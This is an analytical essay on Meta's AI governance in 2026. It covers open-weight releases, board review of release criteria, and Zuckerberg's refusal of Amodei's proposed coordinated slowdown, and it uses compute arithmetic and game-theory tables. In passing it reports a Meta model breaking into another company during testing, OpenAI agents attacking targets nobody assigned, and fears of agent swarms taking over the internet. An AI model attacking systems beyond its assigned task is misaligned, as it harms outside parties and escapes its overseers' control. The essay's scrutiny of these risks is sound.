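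It would need only a very small fraction. Let *f* be the system's share of the world's computing power, and let *m* be how many times more intelligence it gets from each unit than everyone else does. It outweighs everyone else when

*f* × *m* > 1 − *f*

which is the same as *f* > 1/(*m* + 1). With *m* at 100, the system needs just under 1% of the world's computing power. This is the same arithmetic that gives Class B stock its majority at Meta. There *m* is 10, for ten votes per share, and one eleventh of the stock is enough.

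Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough computing capacity for people to direct the "significant majority" of it, while the labs still devote enough to self-improvement to keep up. On his own figures, even a 90% share would not be enough, because self-improving systems with the other 10% would have about 92% of the effective intelligence. People would have to keep more than 99% of the computing power to stay ahead.

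If the improvements were passed on and everyone's personal agent also became 100 times more efficient, 90% of the computing power would again mean 90% of the intelligence. This could happen, since Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that labs copy each other's innovations within months. But his plan then depends on the self-improving systems not getting much further ahead during those months, and he gives no reason to expect they won't.

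He also hopes that several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time so that their systems can check each other, though he admits it isn't clear that anyone could expect those systems to be benevolent. If there are signs of harmful behaviour, he wants labs to "coordinate and adjust appropriately", but he doesn't explain what would count as a sign or who would decide. The only concrete part of the plan is to build many data centres, which Meta was already doing.

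### What the critics said

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and asked why Meta thought that anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). The objection is serious because a balance of power among people protects them only if their agents do what they are told, and a billion agents that nobody can control may be no safer than one. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Zuckerberg argues in his essay that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

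Chan and Ortutay also quoted Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future. He found Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agreed with him about open-source AI. Lane thought people would need shared access to this technology to protect things like voting systems from AI hackers. But he complained that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

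Lane's point about corporate interests also applies to safety. Zuckerberg wants many different agents that compete and check each other, and would like labs to build models with different values, but the more successful Meta is, the weaker those checks would be. If billions of people used copies of one Meta model, their agents would all share its flaws, and might all miss the same attack or go wrong in the same way.

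Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* offered the cynical reading that Zuckerberg wanted to join the AI leaders who publish long essays about humanity's future. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether his argument is right. It's more relevant that he was warning against concentrated power while holding a majority of the votes at Meta. He addressed this by writing that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed, and by promising to give Meta's independent directors a say over releases.

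### What Meta actually published

In the essay, Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The company released one, Muse Glimmer, that day and said it would release the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

Muse Glimmer is a small model with 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distilling the larger Muse model, which means training the small model on Muse's outputs. Verdict reported that Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics chip. Hugging Face (2026) hosts the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell what they download. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the licence "a step up from the janky Llama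 licenses of old", which had excluded Meta's largest rivals.

Muse Glimmer was more open than Llama had ever been, but publishing it risked little because it was far smaller than Meta's best models. It was also built to run on people's own machines, so withholding the weights would have defeated much of its purpose.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model so far, on September 2. Wang said it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. The EU's AI Act gave Meta little extra reason to publish. It exempts open-source models from some requirements, but not models it classifies as posing systemic risk, which are likely to include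 frontier models.

Later that month, Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that some labs were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", and called this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was objecting to labs that keep a model from the public altogether. This was consistent with Meta's decision to let people use Muse Spark 1.3, but his standard would still allow a lab to keep its weights secret.

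Meta released the promised weights on October 15, more than nine weeks after the essay. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced them under a new name, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is version 1.2. Meta's record for the year up to that point was as follows:

| Model | Available to users | Weights published | Licence for the weights |
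|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | No | None |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | No | None |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | August 10 | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | October 15 | Muse Model License |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Undecided at release | None |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had given the size of new models as a reason to hold some of them back, but Meta advertised that this one could run on two Apple desktop computers. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which fits within the two computers' combined memory of about 1,000 gigabytes. The computers are expensive, but a small business or a criminal could own them.

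The licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Meta called its commercial terms "limited" and said they would let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay or ask permission.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be open, and said that the model met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results alongside the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later. Meta should have published the full report first, because nobody can undo the release. The model is also the successor to the one that broke into another company. It came out ten weeks after Meta disclosed the break-in, when the promised retrospective was apparently still unpublished.

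These releases suggest that commercial competition explains Meta's choices better than safety does. Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 six weeks after version 1.3 had replaced it as the company's best model. If danger had been the main reason for keeping Muse Spark closed in April, Meta should have found it harder to publish a later and presumably more capable version. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that Meta lost little by giving away a model because leads in AI lasted only months. In the August essay he wrote that leads were short and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". A company that believes this will want to sell its newest model and give away the previous one, as Meta has done so far.

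Safety may still have played a part. Meta had six months to develop better safeguards for a downloadable model, and it may have succeeded. The most useful evidence would be Meta's rating of version 1.2 for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, since an attacker who removed them would have roughly that model. Meta did not give that rating in its announcement.

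## Giving the board power over release criteria

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to be "a sole decision-maker" on deploying superintelligence. He promised that Meta would therefore give its directors a part in decisions to release models. Such a decision arose two months later, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open and somebody at the company had to decide that the model was safe enough to release.

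### What Zuckerberg granted

Zuckerberg wrote in one sentence of Meta's essay that the company "is implementing a governance structure" under which its "independent board of directors" can approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

Approving release criteria would give the directors power over the rules. Managers might propose that Meta won't publish the weights of any model that could materially help someone make a biological weapon, and the directors would accept the rule or send it back. The wording would determine how much a rule constrains managers. They would have little room for interpretation if a model had to stay below a fixed score on a named test, but would still make the decision themselves if its risks only had to be "acceptable".

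Reviewing compliance means judging whether each model meets the criteria. Zuckerberg didn't say whether the directors would do this before or after a release. The timing matters most for open weights, which Meta can't recall after their release.

Zuckerberg did not mention letting the directors veto a release, and he did not say what would happen if they found that a model failed the criteria. He might fix the model, hold it back, ask them to loosen the criteria, or release it anyway.

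Delaware law puts directors above a company's managers, so Meta's board could already have forbidden the release of Llama 2. The missing veto therefore matters less than it first appears. Zuckerberg gave the directors no new legal power, but he did offer them a regular review of releases. If managers have to bring them the criteria and test results every time, the directors have to form a view and can't claim afterwards that nobody told them. That would be an improvement on 2023, when the board apparently played no part in the Llama releases.

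Journalists read his sentence in different ways. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) kept close to his wording. The technology site SiliconANGLE reported that the board would "define" the criteria, which is a bigger job than approving a draft. Alex Heath's newsletter Sources reported that a new, independent committee of the board would approve the criteria and audit compliance. Zuckerberg doesn't mention a committee in the essay, though Heath may have heard about one from Meta. A committee would matter in practice because independent directors could meet without Zuckerberg, who chairs the full board.

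On any of these readings, the directors' role covers only releases. But a Meta model broke into another company during a test, and a system that improves itself could become dangerous long before its release. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous course was for labs to train powerful models and keep them, and if Meta did that, the directors would have no release to review.

### Nothing published

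By early December 2026, Meta appeared to have published no charter, board resolution or filing that put the promise into effect. Outsiders therefore don't know which directors do the work, what criteria they have approved, or whether they have started.

ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, detected an update to the web page for Meta's Frontier AI Framework on August 11, the day after the essay. Only the list of news headlines beside the policy had changed, and one of the new headlines was the essay's title. This is weak evidence, because Meta had already replaced that framework in April.

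Meta's public committee charters date from a reorganisation of the board in June 2025. Before then, Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) made one committee responsible for privacy and product compliance, including compliance in "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation", and its *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024) made another responsible for overseeing the accounts and certain risks. The reorganisation merged audit, privacy and product compliance into one committee and combined risk with strategy in another. Meta told shareholders in its 2026 proxy statement that the new structure had made the board more effective.

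The change may well have helped with other subjects, but it left AI as a small part of a long agenda. Under Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), the committee oversees compliance for generative AI alongside cybersecurity, young users' well-being, tax, the auditors, whistleblower complaints and the financial statements. The 2024 wording had at least mentioned the development of AI.

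The risk and strategy committee would be the more natural committee to decide on dangerous models. But Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) only directs it to review plans and recommend how to balance growth against risk. The charter does not cover model releases or require members to be independent, and the board can remove members at any time.

Either committee could have taken on the new job without a new charter, because both existing charters let the board delegate further duties. The lack of a public document therefore doesn't prove that the directors have done nothing, but it leaves outsiders with no rule to check their work against. Even a published charter would be a fairly soft commitment, since both existing ones include a statement that they create no legally binding obligations by themselves.

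Meta can document its directors' work when it has a reason to. In October, Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) reported that a special committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the plan for non-voting stock.

### Who would do the reviewing, and with what help

In the summer of 2026, Meta's *Management* page listed four members of the risk and strategy committee. The chair, Charlie Songhurst, is a technology investor who once ran corporate strategy at Microsoft. The other members are Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who opposed restrictions on open AI; John Arnold, a former energy trader who now runs a philanthropy; and Dana White, the chief executive of the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

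Arnold also sits on the audit and privacy committee, with Peggy Alford and its chair, Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey partner and US Treasury official. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, helped found a biomedical research institute, so he is probably closer than the other directors to the science behind biological risk, but he had no committee seat. None of the directors' biographies mentions experience in AI safety or biosecurity.

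Directors don't need to be experts if they can get expert help. Audit committees rely on outside auditors because few of their members could check a large company's accounts themselves. Meta's committees can likewise hire their own advisers at the company's expense. But an adviser on AI would need access to the model, the test results and the people who ran the tests, and Zuckerberg did not promise any of this. Timing could also be a problem, because Meta dated its safety report on the first Muse Spark model twenty days after the launch. Directors who wanted to review a model before its launch would have to see unpublished results.

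Meta's directors already have much better access when the subject is privacy. Under the Federal Trade Commission's order, an outside assessor examines the company's privacy programme. The audit and privacy committee can reject management's choice of assessor, and only a majority of the committee can remove the assessor. Every quarter, the directors meet the assessor without managers present. Committee members must understand privacy compliance, and the board can't add or remove a member unless a separate committee of independent directors recommends it.

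Meta could adopt all of these arrangements for model releases. Its directors could choose an outside testing company, give it access before launch, and hear its findings without Zuckerberg or Wang in the room. The directors would then know if a model had failed, though they would still need a rule about what happens next. Meta accepted these arrangements for privacy because a regulator demanded them, and no regulator has done so for AI releases.

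### Releases since August

Meta continued to release models after the promise, including Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark 1.3 and the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In September it launched Muse, a personal agent that acts on a user's behalf. On October 12 it introduced its most capable models so far, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

No known public account describes directors approving, delaying or rejecting any of these releases. Muse Glimmer is very unlikely to have gone through the new process, because Zuckerberg said that day that Meta was still implementing it. The other releases might have. Meta took nine weeks to publish the Muse Spark 1.2 weights, and directors may have asked for more testing in that time, but it is at least as likely that the engineers needed it for extra safety training. It is unclear whether the directors had approved the thresholds that Meta said the model met.

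Meta is more open about the engineering side of safety. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at the superintelligence lab, explained at length how the agent works so that people could judge how far to trust it. A page naming the directors who review releases and describing what they look at would take much less effort to write and would not reveal technical secrets.

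The pace of releases is another difficulty. Meta released models four times between August 10 and October 15, about once every two to three weeks. If the risk and strategy committee still meets as rarely as it did in 2025, it would have to review most models after launch or approve them between meetings based on a summary from management.

### He elects the people who check him

Even a well-designed review has to contend with Zuckerberg's votes, because he would be submitting his decisions to people he can replace.

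Meta's *Charter of the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee* (2025) gives the directors one modest protection. The board can nominate only people that committee recommends, and the committee's members must all be independent. Zuckerberg therefore can't have the board nominate friendlier candidates without the committee's approval. But he can still bypass the nominations by replacing directors through written consent.

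Still, overriding a refusal could hurt him. Suppose the directors found that a model failed the criteria, and Zuckerberg replaced them and released it. If the model then harmed people, plaintiffs, prosecutors and senators would ask for the directors' findings. Some of his researchers might also quit. A chief executive who cared only a little about a launch date would surely rather wait a month.

This deterrent depends on people finding out. Zuckerberg did not promise to publish the directors' conclusions, and directors normally keep their disagreements private. But a single director could alert the public by resigning. American securities rules generally require a listed company to report a director's resignation within four business days, and to describe any disagreement over the company's operations or policies that led to it. The director would lose their seat on the board, however, and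 the disclosure might come too late to stop the release.

Publicity doesn't always favour the directors, either. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts how OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, for being "not consistently candid". He was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, even though no shareholder had the votes to reinstate him. The directors had hurt their case by explaining so little. Directors who could point to a written criterion and a failed test would be in a stronger position, which may be the best reason to have them approve criteria in advance.

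Another reply to the objection is that Meta's directors owe duties to all the shareholders, whoever elected them. A director who approved a release to please Zuckerberg could face a lawsuit, and one who had seen the test results would find it harder to claim ignorance. But these duties don't extend to the public. Suppose Meta is worth $1.5 trillion and a release would add $5 billion to its value, but has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss is $1.5 billion, so they come out about $3.5 billion ahead. A director who thought only about the value of Meta's stock would approve the release, even though everyone else's expected loss is $20 billion.

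Zuckerberg replied in the essay that the chief executives of all the leading labs have extensive authority over releases. This is true, and he encouraged the others to adopt similar structures. But at the two labs he most often competes with for researchers, the chief executive can't single-handedly replace the people who are supposed to check him.

OpenAI has a safety committee of board members that can delay launches over safety concerns, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (2024). Under the company's 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors and choose their own successors. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos criticised the trust in Tech Policy Press because trustees serve only one-year terms and shareholders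 can override it.

These bodies have their own weaknesses. OpenAI's committee doesn't publish its decisions, and an article in Just Security complained that the committee had not stopped the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. Meta's directors might be more diligent, but if they refused a release, they would depend on Zuckerberg's restraint in a way that OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors do not depend on their chief executives.

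### The Oversight Board as a precedent

Meta has handed over some of Zuckerberg's power before. In 2018, Facebook announced that it would create an Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts separate from the board of directors. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had accepted that executives should not make such consequential decisions about online speech alone. Zuckerberg gave much the same reason in 2026 for involving the directors in AI.

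Under its 2019 charter, the Oversight Board can overrule Meta about individual pieces of content. If it decides that a post should go back up, Meta has to restore it unless doing so would break the law. On general policy the Oversight Board can only make recommendations, which Meta has to respond to but need not follow (Oversight Board, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

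In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, replace it with user-written notes, and loosen its rules on hateful speech. These were among the biggest changes to its content policy since the Oversight Board began work, and Meta made them without first putting them to the Oversight Board. The Oversight Board later criticised them as hasty, according to Improve the News' *Meta's Oversight Board Voices Concern Over Content Policy Changes*. Meta had broken no promise, because it had only agreed to be bound on individual cases. In 2026, Meta announced tests of the user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs again responded afterwards (Oversight Board, 2026).

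The August promise reverses that division of power. Meta's directors are supposed to approve the release criteria, so Zuckerberg couldn't loosen them overnight as he did the speech rules. But the directors only review individual models, whereas the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts are final. Zuckerberg could therefore release a model that fails the criteria without breaking the promise. Meta would have a much stronger check if one group had the power both to approve the rules and to make final decisions on individual cases.

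The Oversight Board's members are also harder to remove than Meta's directors. They serve three-year terms, and the trustees who oversee the panel can remove them for misconduct but not for their decisions. Meta provides all of the panel's funding, so it could eventually weaken the panel by cutting that funding. Still, unlike Meta's directors, the panel has criticised Meta in public for years. Meta probably had good reason not to give the panel authority over its model releases, since the panel's members are experts in speech and human rights rather than pathogens or hacking.

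The panel still wants a role in AI. In July 2026 it published a study of whether AI models restrict political speech. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the study as an attempt to extend the panel's influence beyond Meta. No other company had publicly shown interest. On October 1 the panel addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). The panel has an interest in persuading AI companies that they need outside overseers, but it also knows better than almost anyone what happens when a company designs its own oversight.

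Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the panel, had already said that good design would give overseers fixed terms, funding that the company can't take back, and protection from removal except for cause. They also want decisions to be published with reasons. Yoshino discussed the proposal with Frazier and Klonick in August on the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026).

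Meta's directors have no such protection from removal, and they have published no decisions about models. Meta could immediately start publishing the criteria and the directors' conclusion about each release. Zuckerberg could also promise not to remove a director over a safety review, though he could break that promise unless he put it into the company's charter. He has shown no sign of doing either. In September he said it was up to each AI company to make sure its own technology was safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Under that approach, the safety of Meta's models depends heavily on a review that the company has not yet described.

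## Refusing a coordinated slowdown, autumn 2026

In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that each AI company should see to the safety of its own technology. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Meta's rival Anthropic, who had just asked the leading companies to slow down together.

People in the field call a coordinated slowdown "pacing the frontier", a phrase from a statement that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Meta, signed in July. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of Zuckerberg's staff therefore wanted the option of a slowdown before he turned it down.

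### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for thinking the time to slow down had already come. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

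He didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for the others.
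2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic's CEO conceded that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or hack anyone and researchers had little to learn from them, but argued that researchers could now put an extra year or two to good use. "We owe it to humanity to try," he wrote, in a line Chen (2026) quoted on September 12 in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*.

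Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed him. But a slowdown also suits companies already ahead, because it preserves their lead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company still catching up therefore had reason to be suspicious, even though the danger was no less real.

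### Zuckerberg's answer

Zuckerberg replied on X on September 15, without naming Anthropic. According to ABC News, he wrote that every lab already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and that companies faced "significant liability" for harm. He added that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, in a passage quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

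He was blunter with NBC News later that month. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He said a lab that finds a problem should take whatever time it needs to fix it. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he rejected coordination again in an October interview with the Financial Times.

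Zuckerberg is right that a company can slow down by itself, and that customers would abandon an agent that wasted their money. But customers punish faults they notice and that hurt them. The victims of the summer's break-ins were other companies, and the Meta and Anthropic models involved were still being tested, so there were no customers to lose. Companies are also liable for harm to outsiders, but no company can pay more in damages than it owns. OpenAI had all the incentives Zuckerberg described, yet its leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins started, according to a New York Times report that Basu described.

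His argument about China is harder to dismiss. He wrote in his August essay that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument in September, according to the Korean report *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다* (정, 2026). Amodei shares the worry, which is why his plan has a third step. How much the objection matters depends on the size of the American lead. A country six months ahead would still lead after losing one month, but probably not after losing twelve. Zuckerberg was also about to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Chinese developers could then download.

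Zuckerberg and Amodei had similar concerns about AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg wrote that labs should commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", but he left each lab to decide for itself. Ten days later he said in an interview that Meta was building a five-gigawatt cluster to train models, and that enough computing power could reach human-level AI by brute force, according to 龙's Chinese summary, *扎克伯格谈Muse*.

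### The delay of the Muse agent

Zuckerberg's best evidence was that Meta, by his account, had held back Muse, the personal agent it launched in early September, for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote.

No independent confirmation of his account of the delay has surfaced, so outsiders can't tell when Meta first meant to launch Muse, what its testers found or how long the repairs took.

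The product does seem to have needed a lot of security work. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's data centres, and can't read the passwords it uses. A second agent, Sentinel, watches the data going in and out and blocks risky actions until the user approves them, 龙 explains. Muse also has to ask before it logs in somewhere or spends money. According to another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026), Meta was still planning a system that would stop even the company from reading users' content, so it had not waited for every protection to be ready. All this is consistent with a delay for safety, but also with an ambitious product running late.

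Even if the story is entirely true, it shows only that Meta delayed a product. The company kept improving its models, releasing Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 between July and early September. Amodei was asking companies to slow the development of the models themselves.

The wait also seems to have done Meta little harm. Muse reached the top of the American download chart in less than two weeks, and OpenAI didn't unveil its rival agents, Dots, until the end of the month. Zuckerberg deserves some credit for waiting, if he did. But an agent that leaked passwords would have hurt Meta's customers and ruined the launch, so he had a strong business reason to fix it first. A better test of his caution would be a delay that protected people who weren't Meta's customers while a competitor took the market.

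### The White House accord

In mid-August Trump phoned Zuckerberg about a proposed national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Zuckerberg raised objections but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan. He wanted the regulator's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relied on a White House official's account to Business Insider.

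On September 24, Zuckerberg sat beside Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Their conversation produced the idea for an industry pledge, as *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered support for it. Five people told Politico much the same story, and Meta declined to comment, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

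Trump hosted a lunch for the industry's leaders on September 29. Little is public about what they discussed, but the lunch ended with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but their companies didn't sign.

The signatories agreed that companies building the most advanced models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

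1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord has no penalties, no deadlines and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to".

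The accord still commits Meta to more than Zuckerberg promised in August. He had offered his directors a role in releases. A committee under the accord would also hear about models during training, the stage at which Meta's break-in happened. Meta appears to have published nothing about how it will carry out this commitment.

Zuckerberg was circulating an industry-wide agreement within days of saying that the industry didn't need to coordinate. These positions are consistent if he accepts common checks but no common limit on speed. His draft also gave Trump something to sign that would not slow anyone down. Trump needed little persuading, as he promised that day never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, 2026) and had said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate it (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at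 White House*, 2026). Amodei's second step needed the government's support and his third needed its diplomats, so Trump could have blocked both even if Zuckerberg had supported them.

### When one refusal defeats an agreement

In October, Forlini quoted an X user who wrote that "one defection breaks the entire strategy", because everybody else then has to speed up or be overtaken. Forlini called Meta the possible "weakest link". The argument is sound under some conditions, which a small example with invented numbers can illustrate.

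In this hypothetical example, two labs, Meta and a rival, can each race or slow down. If both race or both slow down, each earns 6. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. Racing also risks a disaster, so for every lab that races, each lab subtracts *d*, the harm it expects to suffer as a result. The labs may disagree about *d*. Here, the rival puts it at 3.5 and Meta at 1. The rival's result comes first in each pair.

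| | Meta slows down | Meta races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival slows down | 6, 6 | −1.5, 8 |
| Rival races | 5.5, 1 | −1, 4 |

Meta does better by racing whether the rival slows down (8 instead of 6) or races (4 instead of 1). The rival would slow down if Meta did, since it would get 6 instead of 5.5. But if Meta races, the rival does better by racing too (−1 instead of −1.5). Both labs therefore race, although each would prefer that both slow down.

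The rival's behaviour depends on how worried it is. If *d* is above 4, slowing down alone (2 − *d*) beats racing alongside Meta (6 − 2*d*), so the rival would slow down whatever Meta did. If *d* is below 3, it would race even if Meta slowed down. Meta's refusal therefore changes the rival's choice only when *d* is between 3 and 4. Amodei seemed to be in that range in September, since he brought in evaluators unilaterally but would limit speed only as part of an agreement.

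The table also shows that a low estimate of the danger can't fully explain Zuckerberg's refusal. Even with *d* at 1, Meta gets 6 from an agreement that everyone keeps and 4 from a race. He must have thought an agreement was worth less than that, or that the others wouldn't keep it. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, suggested that Zuckerberg didn't want anything to stop Meta from catching up. If a slowdown would have kept Meta in fourth place, with a payoff of 3 instead of 6, racing was the better choice. Zuckerberg would more likely say that slower progress deprives people of useful technology, and that an agreement among a few labs upsets the balance of power he wants.

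A holdout matters much less when it is far behind. Suppose a rival that slowed down while Meta raced would get 5 instead of 2, minus only 0.5 for the danger Meta added. The rival would then get 4.5 by slowing down and 2 by racing, so it would slow down even though Meta raced. Meta's refusal would also make no difference if another leading lab, such as one in China, was going to refuse anyway.

The "weakest link" comparison can mislead, too, because a partial slowdown may still be worthwhile. If each of four racing labs had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 34%. If three labs slowed down enough to eliminate their risk, it would be 10%. The comparison works better if the main danger is the first system that can rapidly improve itself, because the fastest lab's pace determines when that system arrives.

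### Meta reaches the frontier

Meta was still a little behind when it refused in September. On October 12 it introduced Muse Wonder, which will power paid versions of the Muse agent, and Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier. In Meta's own tests, its new models beat OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding. Artificial Analysis saw "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models", and another outside firm, Vals, ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, Forlini reported. With the first Muse Spark, Meta had counted on the model's weak hacking skills to limit the danger, and it could no longer do so.

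This gave Meta's refusal more weight because Meta could overtake labs that slowed down. If the other leading labs halved their speed while Meta carried on as before, Meta would gain half a month on them every month. It would draw level after 2*k* months if it started *k* months behind, or move ahead within the first month if it started level. Amodei hoped to gain at least an extra year, which would take two years at half speed, so the others would keep their lead throughout only if Meta started a full year behind.

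Catching up also removed one of Meta's reasons to refuse a slowdown, which would no longer have kept it behind its competitors. Zuckerberg refused anyway, which suggests he wasn't thinking only about Meta's place in the race. But a company that has just caught up may well expect to pull ahead.

In November Amodei (2026) turned to legislation, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a law that would include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement. Such a law would deal directly with an American company that refused to slow down. In the table, any fine above 3 makes slowing down the better choice for Meta whatever its rival does. The law would still not cover foreign labs.

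### What his control added

Zuckerberg could have refused without his voting control of Meta. Huang, who has no comparable control over Nvidia, told a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post that companies should pause an unsafe product but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Microsoft and Amazon didn't even sign the milder accord. Meta's investors would probably have welcomed the refusal, since the company was spending heavily on AI and Wall Street was counting on Muse to bring in revenue.

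Zuckerberg's control of Meta gave him more freedom to join a slowdown than most of his rivals had, but he didn't use it. Slowing down would have left some very expensive data centres earning less than planned, and dispersed shareholders who disliked that could have pressed the board to replace a chief executive who lacked voting control. Zuckerberg could have accepted the loss and kept his job. Altman's support for Amodei shows that a chief executive without voting control can at least speak up for a slowdown, but Altman risked very little by doing so while no agreement was in sight.

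Zuckerberg's control matters more for what happens next. If new evidence of danger appeared and he still refused to join a coordinated slowdown, Meta's directors, its investors and the employees who signed the July statement could not make him join. Nobody at Meta could stop him from joining if he changed his mind.

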